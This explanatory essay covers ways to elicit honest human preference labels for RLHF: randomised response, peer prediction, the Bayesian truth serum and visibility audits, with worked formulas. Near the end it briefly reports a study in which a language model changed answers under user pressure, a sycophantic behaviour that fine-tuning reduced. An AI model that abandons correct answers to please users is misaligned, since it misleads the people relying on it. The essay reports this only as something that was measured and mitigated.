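Randomised response, which Warner introduced in 1965, protects people even from whoever collects the data. A rater comparing two answers would do the following:

1. She reads both answers and decides which she prefers.
2. She draws one of four cards without showing it to anyone.
3. Three of the cards tell her to report her real choice, and the fourth tells her to report the other answer.
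4. The developer receives her report but never learns which card she drew.

If she reports the blunt answer and a colleague finds out, she can say that the card made her do it.

The developer can still work out what the group prefers. If a share $p$ of raters really prefer the blunt answer, the share who report it is

$$q = 0.75p + 0.25(1-p) = 0.25 + 0.5p.$$

A true share of 60% therefore appears as 55%. To recover it, the developer turns the formula round:

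$$p = \frac{q - 0.25}{0.5} = \frac{0.55 - 0.25}{0.5} = 0.6.$$

Dividing by 0.5 doubles every chance error in $q$, which quadruples the variance. The developer therefore needs about four times as many labels for the same precision. With 1,000 labels, the standard error is about 1.5 percentage points for direct answers and 3.1 for randomised ones.

A developer can choose a different mix of cards. *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (2025) applies the method to preference data and gives the probability of a true report as

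$$\alpha = \frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{e^{\varepsilon}+1},$$

where a smaller $\varepsilon$ means more privacy and more noise. The four cards correspond to an $\varepsilon$ of about 1.1. If raters told the truth 90% of the time, the developer would need only about 1.6 times as many labels as with direct answers, but a report would give away much more. At 60%, the developer would need about 26 times as many.

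Even the four cards only partly hide a rater's preference. If 60% of raters prefer the blunt answer, a colleague who sees a rater report that preference can be 82% sure it is her real one.

### Training on scrambled choices

Unlike a list experiment, randomised response produces a label for every comparison, so a developer can train a reward model on the results. The developer has to tell the model about the cards, though. Standard training would treat the 55% as real and learn a gap of 0.20 between the two answers, when the true gap is 0.41. To correct for this, the developer fits the reports to

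$$P(\text{reports } A) = 0.25 + 0.5 \cdot \text{sigmoid}(r_A - r_B).$$

*Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback* (2023) develops a method for estimating Bradley–Terry scores from labels scrambled in this way and shows how large the errors can be.

The protection weakens when one person gives many labels. Suppose an employee compares 200 pairs of answers, each with one blunt and one flattering answer, and reports preferring the blunt one 65% of the time. By the same formula, she actually prefers it about 80% of the time. She can still deny any single choice, but not her general preference for blunt answers. Hiding that preference too takes much more noise. According to *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025), this makes randomised response unsuitable for people who contribute many labels, as most paid raters do.

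### Do people trust the cards?

In a meta-analysis cited by Bursztyn and colleagues, randomised response raised reports of stigmatised behaviour by 11 percentage points on average. Some of those extra reports may be mistakes, however, given how poorly the method often did when checked against records.

One weakness of randomised response is that participants may not trust it. In experiments by Coutts and Jann (2011), fewer than 23% of participants in any randomised-response group trusted the method to keep them completely anonymous, although more than 79% said they had fully understood the instructions. The procedure can also make a question seem more sensitive.

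People also have to obey the card, and the correction magnifies the error if they don't. Suppose one in ten of those who should report the blunt answer can't bring themselves to, and report the flattering one instead. The reported share falls from 55% to 49.5%, and the formula gives an estimate of 49%, which is 11 points too low. If one in ten of those who prefer the blunt answer lied when asked directly, the estimate would be 54%.

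Software on the rater's own device could scramble her answer, so that she would only have to click her real choice. She could then no longer disobey the scrambling instructions, but she would still have to trust the software to scramble her answer. Splitting the records is probably enough for most comparisons of chatbot answers. Randomised response makes more sense when raters fear the collector itself.

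### Peer prediction

A paid rater may care more about the client who scores her work than about her colleagues. One remedy is to stop rewarding agreement and, for instance, weight raters according to how stable their errors are, as Alimohammadi and colleagues propose. Peer prediction still scores raters, but is designed to give honest answers the highest scores. It scores a rater by how well her answer helps predict other people's answers, even if those answers differ from hers.

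Chen, Feng and Yu (2024), in *Carrot and Stick*, designed a version for pairwise comparisons, including those used in RLHF. Suppose a rater compares the blunt assessment of the furniture shop with the flattering one, and the client also has a third, noncommittal assessment. A second rater compares the noncommittal one with the flattering one, and a third rater compares it with the blunt one. If the first rater picks the blunt assessment, she

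- gains 2 cents if the other two place the noncommittal assessment above the flattering one but below the blunt one,
- loses 2 cents if they place it above the blunt one but below the flattering one,
- gets nothing otherwise.

If she picks the flattering assessment, the gain and the loss change places.

If she likes the blunt assessment best and knows nothing about other people's tastes, her own opinion is some evidence of theirs. She might expect the noncommittal assessment to beat the flattering one 60% of the time and to beat the blunt one 40% of the time. The chance of the gain is then 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, and the chance of the loss is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. An honest answer therefore earns her 0.4 cents on average, and a dishonest one costs her 0.4 cents.

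Chen and colleagues prove that a rater earns the most by answering honestly when the other raters do, and that no other stable strategy that all the raters share pays more. But they assume that nobody has reason to expect one answer to win before looking at the pair. A rater who has learned that other raters are swayed by flattery might expect the noncommittal assessment to beat the blunt one 60% of the time but to beat the flattering one only 40% of the time. Her honest answer would then lose her 0.4 cents. So the scheme can fail when a rater already knows she is outnumbered, which is the situation where consensus scoring does the most harm.

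The scheme also costs more to run, because the linked pairs it needs can multiply the number of comparisons by up to six. Chen and colleagues tested the payments on existing data about tastes in sushi and music, collected from people who were not trying to earn the payments. In that data, honest answers would have earned more than altered ones.

When people do try, they may learn to exploit the rules. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, reviews an experiment by Gao and colleagues in which workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk played a simple peer-prediction game over many rounds. The workers soon settled on dishonest answers that paid better, while workers who got a flat fee were more truthful. Lehmann points out that the game made cheating unusually easy and that honesty took no effort, so peer prediction might do better in harder tasks.

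### The Bayesian truth serum

Earlier forms of peer prediction require the client to know what raters believe about one another. The Bayesian truth serum, which Prelec proposed in 2004, avoids this requirement by having each rater report which answer they prefer and what share of the other raters they expect to choose each answer.

The main part of her score is

$$\ln\left(\frac{\text{actual share who chose her answer}}{\text{share that raters predicted}}\right),$$

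where the predicted share is a kind of average (the geometric mean) of everyone's guesses. The score is positive if her answer is more common than people expected. A second part rewards her for predicting the shares accurately.

The method relies on people treating their own taste as evidence of other people's. Suppose raters who prefer the blunt assessment think 35% of people will choose it, while those who prefer the flattering one think 20% will. A rater who prefers the blunt one expects the others to underestimate its popularity, so she expects it to be surprisingly common. The table shows what each kind of rater would expect to score on the first part if she treated her own estimate as exact and everyone else answered honestly.

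| What the rater really prefers | Score for reporting "blunt" | Score for reporting "flattering" |
|---|---|---|
| Blunt | +0.36 | −0.13 |
| Flattering | −0.11 | +0.04 |

Both kinds of rater do best by telling the truth, even a rater who knows she is in the minority and would have switched to the majority's answer under consensus scoring.

The guarantee depends on raters starting from the same beliefs about the group, revising them in the same way, and expecting one another to be honest. The original method also needs a large group, although later versions work with as few as two or three people. Lehmann notes that people's starting beliefs often differ widely in practice, and that raters who collude can earn at least as much as honest ones.

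### Does the serum work, or only the label on the bottle?

Hardly anyone can follow the scoring formula, so most experiments have just told people that they will earn the most by being truthful. That seems to help. In a study by Weaver and Prelec (2013), participants who answered hypothetically said they would give away 77% of their earnings, while those who had to pay gave 44%. A third group, who also answered hypothetically but were told that honesty would earn them more, said 47%. In a study by Barrage and Lee (2010) of votes on donating to public causes, the same kind of message only partly worked. Support was 81% when the vote was hypothetical, 66% when the message was added, and 40% when the donation was real.

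Lehmann calls this "the intimidation method", because it works whether or not anyone calculates a score. Frank and colleagues (2017) found that also showing people their scores added little. Another of Weaver and Prelec's experiments gives better evidence for the serum itself. Participants said which names they recognised from a list that included invented ones. They saw their scores as they went along, with no message about honesty, and over time they claimed to recognise fewer invented names.

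Telling raters that honesty pays best is also ethically problematic, because it's true only if the other raters are honest and the method's assumptions hold, and a developer can't promise either. A developer who leaves out those conditions is misleading raters to get honest answers, and they may stop believing its other notices, including the one about who can see their choices. Lehmann concludes that the evidence is too weak to recommend any of these methods yet.

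Researchers still use the Bayesian truth serum. *Effort-aware Fairness* (2025) describes a study of what people consider fair in algorithms. The study offered a $5 "honesty bonus" to the tenth of participants who scored highest on a simplified version of the serum.

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) uses peer prediction to evaluate and train language models. In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) had a model answer each true-or-false question several times and rewarded the answers using the truth-serum score. After training, the model changed 4% of its answers under pressure from a user, down from 23%, and its accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%. No human raters took part, so the study offers a way to reduce sycophancy without preference data but little guidance on collecting better data from people.

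### A randomised visibility audit

A developer can measure the audience effect by giving the same pairs of answers to two randomly chosen groups of raters. It tells one group that only the collector can link their choices to their names, and tells the other that named colleagues will see their choices. Both statements must be true, so the developer must actually show the second group's choices to those colleagues. Everything else, including pay and instructions, should be the same for both groups.

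The Berkeley experiment is a good example to follow because its participants had to answer questions about who would see their votes before they could go on. This avoids the problem on X, where many users didn't know that their likes had become private. Raters in both groups should also choose without seeing anyone else's answer, or the audit will mix herding with the audience effect.

The pairs should include some in which colleagues are likely to prefer one answer, such as the two assessments of the shop, and some in which they aren't, such as two spreadsheet formulas. If choices between the formulas shift just as much, something other than approval is probably causing the shift. Before the audit, a separate group of raters should predict which answer in each pair colleagues would approve of. The developer can then count shifts towards that answer, so that a shift towards flattery in one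 pair doesn't cancel out a shift towards bluntness in another.

The number of labels depends on the size of the effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 55% at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(0.6 \times 0.4 + 0.55 \times 0.45)}{(0.60 - 0.55)^2} \approx 1{,}530$$

independent labels. A fall from 60% to 45% would take only about 170 per group. With 100 per group, the audit could reliably detect only shifts of about 20 points, roughly the size of the effect on the less accepted vote at Berkeley.

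Labels from the same person aren't independent, so the developer needs more of them if each rater gives several. If everyone makes 20 comparisons and the correlation between one person's choices is 0.1, the number of labels needed per group rises by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9, to about 4,440. But these could come from 222 people instead of 1,530, which may well be cheaper.

The developer should also count skipped comparisons, in case an audience makes some raters stay silent, as it did at Berkeley.

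### What a dataset should record

Checking an existing dataset for these distortions requires knowing how people gave the ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues say that general checks on whether ratings reflect real preferences need a dataset with the same items repeated in different sessions, equivalent items worded differently, a random order of presentation, and information about the raters. Checking for the effects of visibility requires some further details.

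| Detail to record | Use |
|---|---|
| Who could see the rating, and what the rater was told | Separating public ratings from private ones |
| Any earlier ratings on the screen, and how the page sorted the items | Estimating herding |
| The time of the rating, and whether it was a first or a revised answer | Picking out independent ratings |
| A random code for each rater | Allowing for many labels from one person |
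| How the client checked and paid raters | Identifying consensus scoring |
| What raters knew about AI training | Comparing people who knew with people who didn't |
| Skipped comparisons | Finding out whether people stayed silent |
| The version of the rating screen | Keeping ratings from before and after a redesign apart |

Most of these details describe the set-up rather than the rater, so recording them does little harm to privacy. Information about the raters is riskier. Bursztyn and colleagues cite a finding that postcode, gender and date of birth are together enough to identify 87% of Americans. If a developer publishes all three beside each code, anyone willing to look people up can link ratings to raters again. An age band and a region would usually be enough instead.
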